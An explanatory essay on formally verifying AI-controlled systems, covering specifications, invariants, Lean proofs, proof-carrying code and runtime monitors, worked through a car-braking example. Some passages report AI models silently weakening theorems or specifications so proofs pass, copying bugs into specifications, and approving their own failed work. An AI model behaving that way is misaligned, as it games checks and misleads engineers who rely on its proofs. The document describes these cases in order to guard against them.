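# Proof-carrying code, proof assistants and runtime assurance for AI-controlled systems

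## What has to be verified in a system controlled by AI

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a stated requirement. Computer scientists proposed it for programs, but many people long regarded it as a joke. *50 years of proof assistants* (Paulson, 2025) places the change in attitude in the years after 1994, when a fault in the division circuit of Intel's Pentium processor led to a recall that cost the company nearly half a billion dollars.

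Systems controlled by AI are harder to verify because a component trained on data, usually a neural network, chooses some of the actions, such as how hard a car brakes or where a drone lands. No engineer wrote the rule that the network follows, so engineers cannot check the rule by reading it. But much of the machine around the network is conventionally engineered, and mathematics describes those parts fairly well. Engineers can therefore sometimes prove that the whole machine stays safe while proving almost nothing about the network. How much they can prove depends on which parts of the machine a proof can describe.

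### The parts of the system

In an AI-controlled machine, sensors measure the surroundings, a learned component interprets the measurements or picks an action, ordinary software turns the result into commands, and actuators such as brakes and motors carry out the commands. Engineers call this a closed loop because each action changes the surroundings, which the sensors then measure again.

Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, divides Autoware, an open-source driving platform, into four stages. Perception turns raw sensor data into a list of objects and an estimate of the car's own position. Planning computes a path as a series of waypoints, control converts the path into a steering angle and an acceleration, and the vehicle executes them and reports its new state. Information can be lost or change its meaning at each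 handover, so Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that a network's strong benchmark score establishes nothing about the integrated system.

Ordinary software is the easiest part to describe, because the programming language defines what each instruction does and chips follow their digital design very closely. *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* calls this fidelity unprecedented in human history, since chips perform the same logical function billions of times a second for years without a mistake. Mechanical parts follow their models much less closely. Brakes heat up, tyres wear, and no car moves exactly as its differential equation predicts. Engineers allow for this difference with margins, for instance by assuming weaker brakes than the car has.

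Once training has stopped, a neural network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, and anyone who has the file can describe it exactly. But nobody can write down what a network that processes camera images ought to do. "Report a pedestrian whenever there is one" requires a definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels, and no such definition exists. Sensors raise a similar problem. A proof about stopping at a stop sign contains a symbol for the sign's position, but, as Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020) observe in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, no real car receives that position as an input. The car has to calculate it from video, radar or laser measurements, and a proof that starts from the symbol does not cover that step.

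### The basic terms

A specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a system must or must not do. "The lift should be safe" is too vague to be a specification, but "Whenever the doors are open, the speed of the cabin is zero" becomes one when written in symbols. It is still a weak requirement, because a lift that never moves satisfies it.

A proof about a system is really about a model, which is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. A road map is also a model, and a driver can use one to establish that a route to the coast exists, then find the bridge closed. *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* credits the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz with the view that every definitive statement that a system is stable or safe is a statement about a model. Such a statement applies to the system only as far as the model matches it.

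Most safety proofs rely on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step of the system preserves. If someone transfers money between their own two accounts without fees, both balances change but the total doesn't, so the total after a million transfers can be known without following each one. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies the same reasoning to a deliberately simplified car. The car starts at a position *p* greater than zero and must never reach zero. At least once every *T* seconds, its controller picks a velocity *v*, which takes effect at once and must satisfy *p* + *Tv* > 0, where *p* is the car's current position. If the car moves towards zero, it is closest at the end of the interval, when its position is still at least *p* + *Tv*. Every interval that starts with *p* > 0 therefore ends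 with *p* > 0, so the car never reaches zero, however long it runs.

A proof is a finite chain of steps, each following from earlier ones by a stated rule. For example, if two children each bring an odd number of sweets, they can always share the total equally. Each child's sweets form pairs with one left over, and the two left over make another pair. This short argument covers every odd number.

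The trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved correct. A customer who weighs apples on a shop's scale has to trust the scale, but not the grocer. Verification likewise aims to let people trust something small and well examined instead of something large. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper on AI systems in general, calls for similar components under slightly different names: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

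### Tests, proofs and checks during operation

A test runs the system on some inputs and compares the result with the requirement. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra held that testing can be used to reveal the presence of bugs "but never to show their absence". *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on that remark, includes an exception that Dijkstra allowed: if the number of possible inputs is finite, one can try them all. This is feasible for a single decision by a controller that reads only a distance and a speed, each rounded to a few thousand values. It is not feasible if the controller reads a camera, because a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, can take 256 to the power 1,800,000 values.

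Testing on a sample is also difficult because the failures of interest are rare. Civil aviation counts an event as "extremely improbable" at a probability of one in a billion, according to Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. A single aircraft would have to fly for more than 114,000 years to log a billion hours. Strictly speaking, any change to the software restarts the count.

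A proof covers every input within its model, including those nobody thought of, but the restriction to the model is a serious one. Prebet and colleagues proved a highway controller safe for journeys of any length, but they also found that the simulator supplied with the problem did not behave as the written specification required. Networks trained in that simulator had therefore learned to drive in slightly different conditions from those modelled in the proof.

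A check during operation covers only the present case. For example, it tests whether the acceleration a network proposes is acceptable given the car's current speed and distance from an obstacle. The check does not require knowledge of how the network arrived at its proposal, but it gives no assurance in advance, depends on sensor data, and is useless unless the system has something safe to do when the check rejects a proposal.

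Proofs and runtime checks work best together. In the cartoon car, an engineer proves once, before the car moves, that any velocity *v* satisfying *p* + *Tv* > 0 keeps the car safe. The car then checks this inequality in every cycle, which a cheap processor can do in a fraction of a millisecond. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so the network can be as large and obscure as its makers like.

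### Three methods and the moment at which each acts

A proof assistant is a program in which people, and now AI systems, build proofs before the system runs. It checks every step against a small set of logical rules. A small part of the program, the kernel, makes the final check, so even if the automation is complex and faulty, any invalid proof it produces is rejected. The kernel cannot detect a wrong definition, though. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) gives the example of a multiplication that someone has defined so that it is not multiplication. Paulson (2022) reports in *Thoughts on user interfaces for theorem provers* that some people regard N. G. de Bruijn's AUTOMATH as the first proof assistant. The kernel design comes from Robin Milner's Edinburgh LCF and a predecessor at Stanford. Later systems include Isabelle, in which researchers verified the operating-system core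 seL4, and Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) traces this history. The labour of writing proofs used to limit the method to small, highly valued pieces of software, but that limit is receding. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with the AI model Claude in about 17 million lines of Lean. Fukui (2026) recounts in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* that within a day independent checkers had accepted it and two Lean organisations had certified both the proof and the statement that it proves.

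Proof-carrying code lets the recipient of a program check that it is safe before running it. The recipient publishes a safety policy, and the supplier sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, by George Necula and Peter Lee, introduced the idea in 1996 for small programs that run inside an operating system. Checking the proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds and was done only once. The recipient doesn't need to know who wrote the program, or whether a person wrote it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a model that generates code can stay outside the trusted computing base if a small, trustworthy checker validates everything it delivers. The checkable evidence is called a certificate, and it can accompany a single action or a controller as well as a program.

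Runtime assurance acts while the system operates. A monitor watches the system's state and the main controller's commands, and a backup controller replaces or alters those commands when safety requires it. The idea owes much to the Simplex architecture, which pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple, verified one. Runtime assurance has already saved lives in aircraft where a human pilot was the unverified controller. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its collision-avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues, who describe the incident, stress that the mechanism does not depend on how the main controller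 works inside. The same approach can therefore be used when the main controller is a neural network. Car makers have begun to build similar systems. NVIDIA describes its driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA as a learned system for the core driving with a "classical safety stack" running in parallel.

### A vehicle that must stop

Most of the detail can be explained with one example. A car drives along a straight road towards a stationary obstacle, and a learned controller chooses its acceleration. The requirement is that the car never hits the obstacle.

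| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum acceleration | *A* | 2 m/s² |
| Braking deceleration | *b* | 4 m/s² |
| Longest time between two decisions | *T* | 0.1 s |
| Position and speed of the car | *x*, *v* | vary |
| Position of the obstacle | *m* | fixed |

Fulton and colleagues use the same setup, but with a stop sign as the obstacle and symbols instead of numbers. The control cycle of 0.1 seconds is generous, since Autoware's default is 0.03 seconds. It is an upper limit, so the controller may make its next decision sooner than that but never later.

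At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the car covers 2 metres in one cycle and, under full acceleration, gains 0.2 m/s. Full braking from 20 m/s takes 5 seconds and 50 metres, by the formula *v*²/2*b*. A car travelling at that speed 40 metres from the obstacle has not yet hit anything, but no controller can stop it in time. Checking from moment to moment that the car has not collided is therefore not enough. The monitor must check that the car is in the safe set, the states from which the backup controller, here full braking, can keep it from ever reaching the obstacle.

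The example leaves out steering, slopes and moving obstacles. A pedestrian walking towards the car at 1.5 m/s would shorten the gap by another 7.5 metres while the car braked. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) contains proofs for the harder case of moving obstacles.

Even the simple case rests on assumptions. Fulton and colleagues name three that proofs about physical systems commonly make: that the system knows where the relevant objects are, within some error; that the designer has accounted for everything each agent might do; and that the equation of motion is accurate enough to predict the effects. For the car, this means that the measured distance to the obstacle is right, that nothing else drives onto the road, and that the brakes deliver 4 m/s², which they don't on ice. The proof needs no such assumption about the learned controller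 if a check screens its commands before they reach the pedals, because the model can then let the controller propose any acceleration.

### The order of work

According to the summary of Dijkstra's *Reliability of programs* (1973), a programmer should create a program and its proof together rather than prove the program after it is finished. This is impossible for a neural network, because training produces it whole, but engineers can still develop everything they put around the network alongside its proof.

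Engineers first turn the requirement on the car into a formula and prove it in a proof assistant. Before relying on the machine-checked proof, they examine which axioms it uses and whether the theorem means what its name suggests. Next, they use certificates for software from outside sources and for the individual actions of AI agents. They then prove what they can about the network's outputs on a given set of inputs. To combine these partial results, they write contracts, each of which pairs an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee that the component meets while the assumption holds. A monitor and a backup controller handle errors the network may still make, and a further check during operation compares the real car with the model in the proof.

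The remaining task is to look for the specification gap, the difference between what the engineers proved and what people wanted or what the real car does. Engineers have long separated two questions, which Hobbs and colleagues put as "Did we build the system right?" and "Did we build the right system?" Proof answers a version of the first. The second is becoming the larger share of the human work because AI is taking over the search for proofs. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA, Ammann argues that as this happens, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people must still read with care.

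## Turning a safety requirement into a formula

Before engineers can use a proof assistant to verify a requirement such as "the car never hits the obstacle", they have to turn it into a formula. They name the hazard, choose the variables, state what they assume about the surroundings, write the property, and then look for an invariant that implies it.

### From the hazard to the property

For the example car, the hazard is a collision with the stationary obstacle. The relevant variables are the car's position *x*, its speed *v*, its acceleration and the obstacle's position *m*. Only the gap between the car and the obstacle matters, so it is easier to work with *d* = *m* − *x*. The choice of variables limits what the specification can cover, and these variables leave no way to write a requirement about the car behind.

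The next step is to state the assumptions. These include the car's limits on braking (*b*), acceleration (*A*) and decision time (*T*). *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015), a tutorial that includes a car approaching a stop sign, adds that a braking car does not roll backwards. Without this assumption, a car that follows the equation for constant deceleration would go into reverse after stopping. Everyday words can also mislead. Prebet and colleagues found that the "brake" action in their highway simulator only lowered a target speed. If a car was travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "brake" would lower the target to 15 m/s and the car would speed up.

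The property is that *d* ≥ 0 at every moment. Quesel and colleagues write a complete specification in this form:

start → [(control; motion)*] requirement

The square brackets mean "after every possible run", and the star means that control and motion alternate any number of times. If the car starts in an acceptable state, the requirement must hold after every run. The start condition excludes cars that are already too close to stop in time.

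### The stopping distance as an invariant

To be useful here, an invariant must also imply the requirement. The requirement *d* ≥ 0 is not itself an invariant, because a car that is too close to stop satisfies it now and violates it moments later.

Quesel and colleagues find a better candidate by working out what happens under full braking, the one action that is always available. After *t* seconds of braking, the speed is *v* − *bt*, so the car stops at *t* = *v*/*b*. By then it has covered *vt* − *bt*²/2, which comes to *v*²/*b* − *v*²/2*b*, or *v*²/2*b*. The car can stop in time if the gap is at least that long:

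*d* ≥ *v*²/(2*b*)

At 10 m/s, with *b* = 4 m/s², the car needs 100/8 = 12.5 metres to stop. Braking preserves the condition because the gap and the remaining stopping distance shrink by the same amount as the car slows. Since a stopping distance is never negative, the condition also implies *d* ≥ 0.

### Permission for one more cycle

A car at 10 m/s with exactly 12.5 metres left must brake immediately, and a computer that decides every 0.1 seconds may brake too late. Quesel and colleagues avoid this problem in their first stop-sign model by letting the controller act exactly when the gap equals the stopping distance. They call such a model event-triggered and note that it is often easier to prove. A controller that runs on a clock must account for how far the car could travel before the next decision.

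Suppose it permits full acceleration for a whole cycle. The car covers *Tv* + *AT*²/2 and ends with speed *v* + *AT*. The gap that remains must be at least the new stopping distance:

*d* − (*Tv* + *AT*²/2) ≥ (*v* + *AT*)²/(2*b*)

Multiplying out the square turns the right-hand side into *v*²/(2*b*) + (*A*/*b*)(*AT*²/2 + *Tv*). Moving the distance covered to the same side gives the condition for permission:

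*d* ≥ *v*²/(2*b*) + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*AT*²/2 + *Tv*)

In the factor *A*/*b* + 1, the 1 accounts for the distance covered during the cycle and *A*/*b* for the longer braking distance afterwards. At 10 m/s the car covers 1.01 metres in the cycle, the factor is 1.5, and the threshold is 12.5 + 1.515 = 14.015 metres. If the next decision comes early, the car has travelled less far and gained less speed, so the invariant still holds.

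Prebet and colleagues use the same correction in their highway proof, but replace *A* with the acceleration the controller proposes. A car that holds its speed therefore needs less room than one that accelerates.

| Speed | Gap needed to brake now | Gap needed to hold speed for one cycle | Gap needed to accelerate fully for one cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 3.13 m | 3.63 m | 3.89 m |
| 10 m/s | 12.5 m | 13.5 m | 14.02 m |
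| 20 m/s | 50 m | 52 m | 53.02 m |

If the proposed gentle braking would stop the car before the cycle ends, the formula would wrongly treat the car as reversing for the rest of the cycle. In that case, they instead use the plain stopping distance at that gentler deceleration.

### Safety and liveness

The requirement *d* ≥ 0 is a safety property, which means that something bad never happens. A liveness property means that something good eventually happens, such as the car coming within two metres of the obstacle. A recording of a collision proves that the car violated the safety property, but no recording, however long, can prove that it violated the liveness property, because the car might still get that close later.

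A car that never moves satisfies the safety property. In the stop-sign model of Quesel and colleagues, the controller may always brake, and may stand still once it has stopped, so the proof also covers a controller that does nothing else. A useful car therefore needs a separate requirement to make progress. One way to state this requirement is as a deadline, such as arrival within 60 seconds. This makes progress a safety property too, because a 60-second recording can show a violation.

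Progress is harder to guarantee when a neural network drives. A monitor can reject a dangerous acceleration, but it has nothing to reject if the network never outputs a command to move.

### How specifications fail

Nobody can prove that a specification is the right one, because a proof takes the specification as given. *Testing Specifications In Dafny* (2024) therefore proposes testing specifications much as programmers test code, with different tests for different kinds of faults.

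The specification of a sorting program must require that no number in the output be smaller than the one before it, and that the output contain the same numbers as the input. Without the second requirement, a program that always returns an empty list would count as correct. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a requirement like the second in its specification of a related task.

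Deliberately faulty programs expose omissions of this kind. Yang and colleagues broke correct programs in small ways, collected ten wrong outputs for each of 164 programming problems, and checked whether specifications rejected them. The same method works for the car. Suppose a controller permits full acceleration whenever *d* ≥ *v*²/(2*b*), with no allowance for the cycle. At 10 m/s with 12.5 metres available, the car accelerates for 0.1 seconds and then needs 13.005 metres to stop but has only 11.49. If this controller can be proved safe, something is wrong with the specification or the model.

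Contradictory assumptions do more damage, because anything follows from a contradiction. If the specification has the car start at rest in one line and above 5 m/s in another, a proof assistant will accept a proof that the car never crashes and a proof that it always does. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, retell a mathematical case in which an AI translation assumed that 3 to the power *x* is 5 for a natural number *x*, which is impossible. Finding one state that satisfies all the assumptions, such as a car at 10 m/s with 50 metres to go, shows that they are consistent. The car should be moving in that state, because assumptions that only a parked car can satisfy are consistent but nearly useless.

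A missing requirement is easier to overlook. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that must find the first position of a number in a sorted list. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the number 20 first occurs at position 1, counting from zero. A specification that only requires the answer to point to a 20 also accepts position 3. Worked cases reveal the mistake if they include wrong answers that the specification should reject. When Agarwal and colleagues scored specifications only on the cases they should accept, GPT-5.3-codex's success rate rose from 58% to 77%. For the car at 10 m/s, full acceleration should pass at 15 metres and fail at 13, and full braking should pass at both.

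Researchers usually call a specification unsound if it accepts too much and incomplete if it accepts too little, but *SpecRL* (2026) uses the two words almost the other way round.

Worked cases cover only what somebody thought of, so a second specification, written independently from the same English text, may reveal more. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) points out that a computer can check whether two formulas agree, but not whether a formula agrees with what the user had in mind. A disagreement does not show which version is wrong, however. In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared AI-written specifications with reference ones for 762 tasks. They flagged 61 of the references as suspicious and, on review, judged 36 of those probably defective. After they repaired one reference, 10 of the 11 AI-written specifications that had disagreed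 with it were equivalent to the repaired version.

People also change specifications after writing them. When a proof fails, an engineer can repair the controller, or relax "never reaches the obstacle" to "never reaches the obstacle at more than 5 m/s". The faulty controller above would hit the obstacle at about 3.5 m/s, so the relaxed requirement permits that crash. Sistany (2026) warns in *After Cheap Discovery* that release deadlines encourage such weakening, and that it is hard to detect because it looks like engineering judgement. Tolmach and Klaus see the same incentive for an AI agent whose reward depends on finishing the proof.

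Sistany proposes reviewing changes to a specification as strictly as changes to code. Similarly, in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), at least two researchers independently compared the conditions on each function before and after a language model edited the file, to check that the model had not substituted an easier property. Testing the changed specification on the old collection of faulty programs also helps, because a weakened specification may accept some that the original rejected.

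### Which systems have a specification

These checks work only if a correct specification exists. In *Specifications Don't Exist*, a 2025 article for Galois, Mike Dodds, who plans verification projects for the company's clients, argues that most software has no such specification. He imagines aliens who will spare humanity in exchange for a formally verified version of the compiler GCC. That would be absurdly expensive, but people know roughly how to do it. If the aliens demanded a verified web browser instead, nobody could say what theorem to prove.

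He thinks compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels (very small operating-system kernels) are naturally suited to specification. They have clear boundaries and mathematically simple requirements, which designers and users agree on and which change little as the system evolves. He adds in a footnote that even these specifications depend on half a century of work on the tools for writing them.

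His best evidence is the PDF format, which has a well-maintained standard and many implementations. Makers of PDF readers want them to open as many files as possible, so each reader repairs faulty files in its own way, and two readers may interpret the same file differently. In a large collection, Galois could not classify most files as good or bad. After several years of work, the company had a formal specification, but it didn't match existing readers or settle how readers should behave.

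The usual reply is that people can prove valuable properties without specifying the whole system, and Dodds grants much of this. Rust's borrow checker guarantees that programs are free of memory errors, although nobody has specified what most of those programs should do. Even a single test can serve as a small specification. The newsletter Computer Things gives the example of requiring that the maximum of 1, 3 and 2 be 3. Sistany values partial properties because once a team has ruled out a category of bug, deadline pressure can't later lead it to ship one. But Sistany also notes that if the designers put a trust boundary in the wrong place, a proof will confirm the design with that mistake in it.

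For physical hazards, the reply seems to me to need only a modest condition: that people can state the hazard in measurable quantities.

For many physical hazards, the reply is convincing. Nobody can specify good driving or a good web browser, but the stopping condition has the qualities Dodds looks for: it has only a few variables, hardly anyone would dispute it, and it stays the same if engineers replace the whole network. His argument is stronger when the hazard depends on a concept such as "pedestrian", or on blame. Quesel and colleagues remark that once other vehicles are involved, safety becomes a question of who is at fault in an accident. Somebody also has to decide which partial properties are worth having. Dodds expects that if AI makes proofs easy to produce, engineers will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck, because AI can't tell them what to want.

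### Specifications written by AI

Several groups have measured how well language models write specifications. The best model's score ranged from 16% in one study to 78% in another, partly because the researchers set different tasks and graded them differently.

Yang and colleagues asked six models, the newest from late 2025, to specify 164 short programs in Rocq. A specification passed if a model could prove that it accepted every right answer tested and could not prove that it accepted any of the wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 28% and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 1.2%. These figures understate the quality of the specifications, because a good specification fails if the model can't complete the proofs about right answers. Even for specifications written by human experts, the best model could complete those proofs for only 50 of the 164 problems (30%).

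Agarwal and colleagues avoided this difficulty by turning specifications into programs and running them. They took 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and gave each AI agent 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem. Many of the hidden test cases came from inputs that contestants had devised to break one another's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.8% of the tasks, two other proprietary models solved 51.1% and 57.8%, and three open models solved between 21.5% and 25.5%. Specifying a problem could be harder than solving it. GPT-5.3-codex wrote correct Python programs for 153 of 187 problems that it had specified wrongly.

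Scores are lower for TLA+, a language for describing systems such as distributed databases. In *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026), the strongest model wrote a correct specification 16% of the time, or 26% when it was also given the names used in the interface. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 25 open-weight models on 26 specifications with four styles of prompt. Only one style produced specifications that passed model checking, an automatic search through a system's possible states, and it did so in 56 of 650 runs. The zeros for the other three styles are weak evidence, because they reflect missing modules and conflicting directories.

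A verifier's approval is a poor measure of success, since it shows only that the program meets the specification. Wang, Jiang and colleagues collected 13,716 AI-written files, each with a program, a specification and a proof. The verifier accepted 7,081 of them, but only 42.3% of those also passed a check for triviality, a set of worked cases and a comparison with a reference specification. The rest are not all wrong, because for many, the only problem was a failed attempt to prove that they match the reference. Only 104 of the accepted files had completely empty specifications.

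The most worrying errors occur when the program is faulty. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models English requirements paired with C programs, without revealing whether each program was correct. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 were faulty, and for those a faithful specification should make verification fail. Each model wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. In 185 of the 2,709 attempts on these programs, the faulty program passed verification. In 74 of these cases the specification was too weak to catch the bug, and in the other 111 the model had copied the bug into the specification.

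Hiding the program from the model prevents such copying, but fewer of the resulting specifications pass verification, because a model cannot easily write an invariant for a loop it has not seen. On correct programs, specifications that models wrote from the requirement and the function's interface passed 9% of the time, compared with 23% when they saw only the code. Wang, Chen and colleagues also had the model work out the conditions from the requirement alone, then see the program, write the specification and revise it repeatedly. This raised the share of faithful specifications for faulty programs from 25% to 29%.

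Newer models have overtaken most of those in these studies, and Wang, Chen and colleagues had switched off their models' extended reasoning, so current systems probably do better. But a model that writes more syntactically valid specifications does not necessarily write more faithful ones. GPT-5.5 wrote valid specifications for 81% of the faulty programs and GPT-5.4-mini for 54%, yet their rates of faithful specifications were 26% and 25%. The gap in faithfulness may be somewhat larger, because the automatic marking could not classify many of GPT-5.5's more complex specifications. Models also judge their own work unreliably. Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-codex to judge 191 of its own specifications that had failed a worked case, and it approved 49 of them.

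## Proving the formula in a proof assistant

After choosing a formula, engineers must prove that it holds in the model. For the example car, they must show that if the gap is long enough to stop in at one of the controller's decisions, it is still long enough at the next. The algebra takes half a page, and a careful person could check it by hand, but proofs about real software can run to millions of lines, too many for anyone to check that way. A proof assistant checks short and long proofs in the same way.

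### How a proof assistant works

The work starts with definitions. The car can stop in time if *d* ≥ *v*²/(2*b*), and multiplying by 2*b* removes the fraction. In Lean, a definition of this condition and a theorem about braking can look like this:

```
def Safe (b d v : ℝ) : Prop :=
  0 ≤ v ∧ v^2 ≤ 2*b*d

theorem brake_preserves (b d v t : ℝ)
    (h : Safe b d v) (moving : 0 ≤ v - b*t) :
    Safe b (d - (v*t - b*t^2/2)) (v - b*t) := by
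  obtain ⟨_, room⟩ := h
  constructor
  · exact moving
  · nlinarith
```

The symbol ℝ stands for the real numbers and ∧ for "and". The first two lines define a state as `Safe` if the speed is not negative and the car has room to stop. The theorem has two hypotheses: `h`, that the state is safe now, and `moving`, that the speed is still not negative after *t* seconds of braking. Its conclusion is that the state is safe with the new gap and the new speed. Everything after `by` is the proof.

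The proof is a list of tactics, which are commands that break the current goal into simpler ones or prove it. Here `obtain` splits `h` and gives the name `room` to its second half, *v*² ≤ 2*bd*. Since `Safe` consists of two conditions, `constructor` splits the goal in two. The first is one of the hypotheses, so `exact moving` proves it. For the second, `nlinarith`, a tactic for inequalities between polynomials, multiplies everything out and derives the inequality from `room`.

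As the tactics run, they build a proof object, a complete record of the argument in the system's basic logic. In Lean, a proof of "P and Q" is a pair that contains a proof of P and a proof of Q. A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. The proof object for the theorem above is therefore a function that takes four numbers and two proofs and returns a pair of proofs. The kernel checks this object much as a compiler checks that a program never passes a word where it needs a number. Rocq works like this too. In Isabelle, only the kernel's functions can create a theorem, one inference at a time, and every tactic has to use them. Isabelle normally stores no proof object.

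### Why anyone may write the proof

Like a sudoku, a proof object is hard to produce and easy to check, and the check doesn't depend on who or what produced it. `nlinarith` is a complicated program that may well contain bugs, but the kernel rejects any bad argument it produces. The check stays the same if a language model replaces the tactic or the person who chose it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof scripts one of the best uses for language models because if they "hallucinate nonsense", the checker rejects the attempt and the model has to try again.

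In the interview *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, adds that a proof is data. Its author can export it, and a sceptic can check it with a different program. Two such checkers have correctness proofs of their own. In a presentation, the Lean developers list independent kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean itself. Kernels occasionally have bugs, and the developers point out that a disagreement between two kernels can expose a bug that neither would catch alone.

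The kernel does not protect against an author who also controls the statement. If a model deleted the condition *v*² ≤ 2*bd* from the definition of `Safe`, the theorem would keep its name, its proof would become trivial, and Lean would accept it. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an account by a compiler researcher who uses AI to write proofs, warns that models sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. One precaution is to fix the definitions and statements first and let the model change only the proofs. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* (2025) describes a similar approach, in which an engineer had the AI agent write each theorem with a placeholder for its proof, which Lean calls `sorry`, and fill in the proof in a later step.

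### The proof for the vehicle

The full proof for the car has to cover a whole control cycle, in which the controller either brakes or accelerates. It is easiest to follow with a single quantity, the margin:

*M* = 2*bd* − *v*²

The car has room to stop exactly when *M* is at least zero. Dividing *M* by 2*b* gives the spare distance in metres. The claim is that *M* stays at or above zero until the next decision, at most *T* seconds later, if *M* ≥ 0 when the controller decides and it accelerates only when the condition for permission holds.

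**Braking.** After *t* seconds the speed is *v* − *bt* and the gap is *d* − *vt* + *bt*²/2. The new margin is

2*b*(*d* − *vt* + *bt*²/2) − (*v* − *bt*)²
= 2*bd* − 2*bvt* + *b*²*t*² − *v*² + 2*bvt* − *b*²*t*²
= 2*bd* − *v*²

Full braking leaves the margin unchanged. This holds even if the car stops before the cycle ends, because it then stands still for the rest of the cycle.

**Accelerating.** After *t* seconds the speed is *v* + *At* and the gap is *d* − *vt* − *At*²/2. The new margin is

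2*b*(*d* − *vt* − *At*²/2) − (*v* + *At*)²
= (2*bd* − *v*²) − 2(*A* + *b*)(*vt* + *At*²/2)

Acceleration uses up margin, and it uses up more the longer it lasts, so the worst case is *t* = *T*. The condition for permission from the previous section, multiplied by 2*b*, is

2*bd* − *v*² ≥ 2(*A* + *b*)(*vT* + *AT*²/2)

The car therefore starts the cycle with at least as much margin as a full cycle of acceleration can use up, so *M* cannot fall below zero.

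At 10 m/s and 15 metres from the obstacle, the margin is 8 × 15 − 100 = 20. A full cycle of acceleration uses 2 × 6 × 1.01 = 12.12 and leaves 7.88, or about one metre more than the car needs. At 13 metres the margin is 4, which is less than 12.12, so the controller has to brake.

A neural network will usually propose an acceleration *a* between the two extremes, −*b* and *A*. This consumes 2(*a* + *b*)(*vt* + *at*²/2), which is never more than full acceleration consumes, so the same condition permits any value in that range.

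The car starts with *M* ≥ 0 and every cycle preserves this, so it holds after any number of cycles. Since *v*² is never negative, *M* ≥ 0 implies 2*bd* ≥ 0. Because *b* is positive, *d* ≥ 0, which means the car has not hit the obstacle.

The proof above assumes the formulas for speed and distance. A more thorough proof would derive them from the differential equation of motion. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, contains the necessary calculus, and KeYmaera X, the tool that Prebet and colleagues used, has built-in rules for differential equations.

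### What a stuck proof can mean

Often a tactic fails and leaves a goal that the author cannot finish. The car gives an example of each of the common reasons.

The proof may lack a lemma, a smaller fact that the author has to prove first. In the acceleration case, an automatic tactic may fail to derive that the car covers no more distance in *t* seconds than in *T*. If the author proves this separately, from *vt* ≤ *vT* and *t*² ≤ *T*², the tactic can use it to complete the proof.

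The statement may also be false as written even though the design is sound. Suppose the engineer forgot to say that *b* is positive. The theorem about braking can still be proved, but the final step to *d* ≥ 0 fails. With *b* = −4, *d* = −15 and *v* = 10, the condition *v*² ≤ 2*bd* becomes 100 ≤ 120, so a car 15 metres beyond the obstacle counts as safe. Adding the assumption *b* > 0 fixes the statement.

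Sometimes the system itself is at fault. For the faulty controller from the previous section, which may accelerate whenever *M* ≥ 0, the author has to derive

2*bd* − *v*² ≥ 2(*A* + *b*)(*vt* + *At*²/2)

from nothing more than 2*bd* − *v*² ≥ 0. At 10 m/s with 12.5 metres left, the left side is 0 and the right side reaches 12.12 by the end of the cycle. No lemma will help. But the goal on the screen is almost exactly the condition that the controller should have checked, so the failed proof also shows how to repair it.

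Trying a few numbers can quickly show that a statement is false rather than just difficult to prove. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary statement is provable. But Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides inequalities between polynomials over the real numbers, like those for the car, though it can be very slow.

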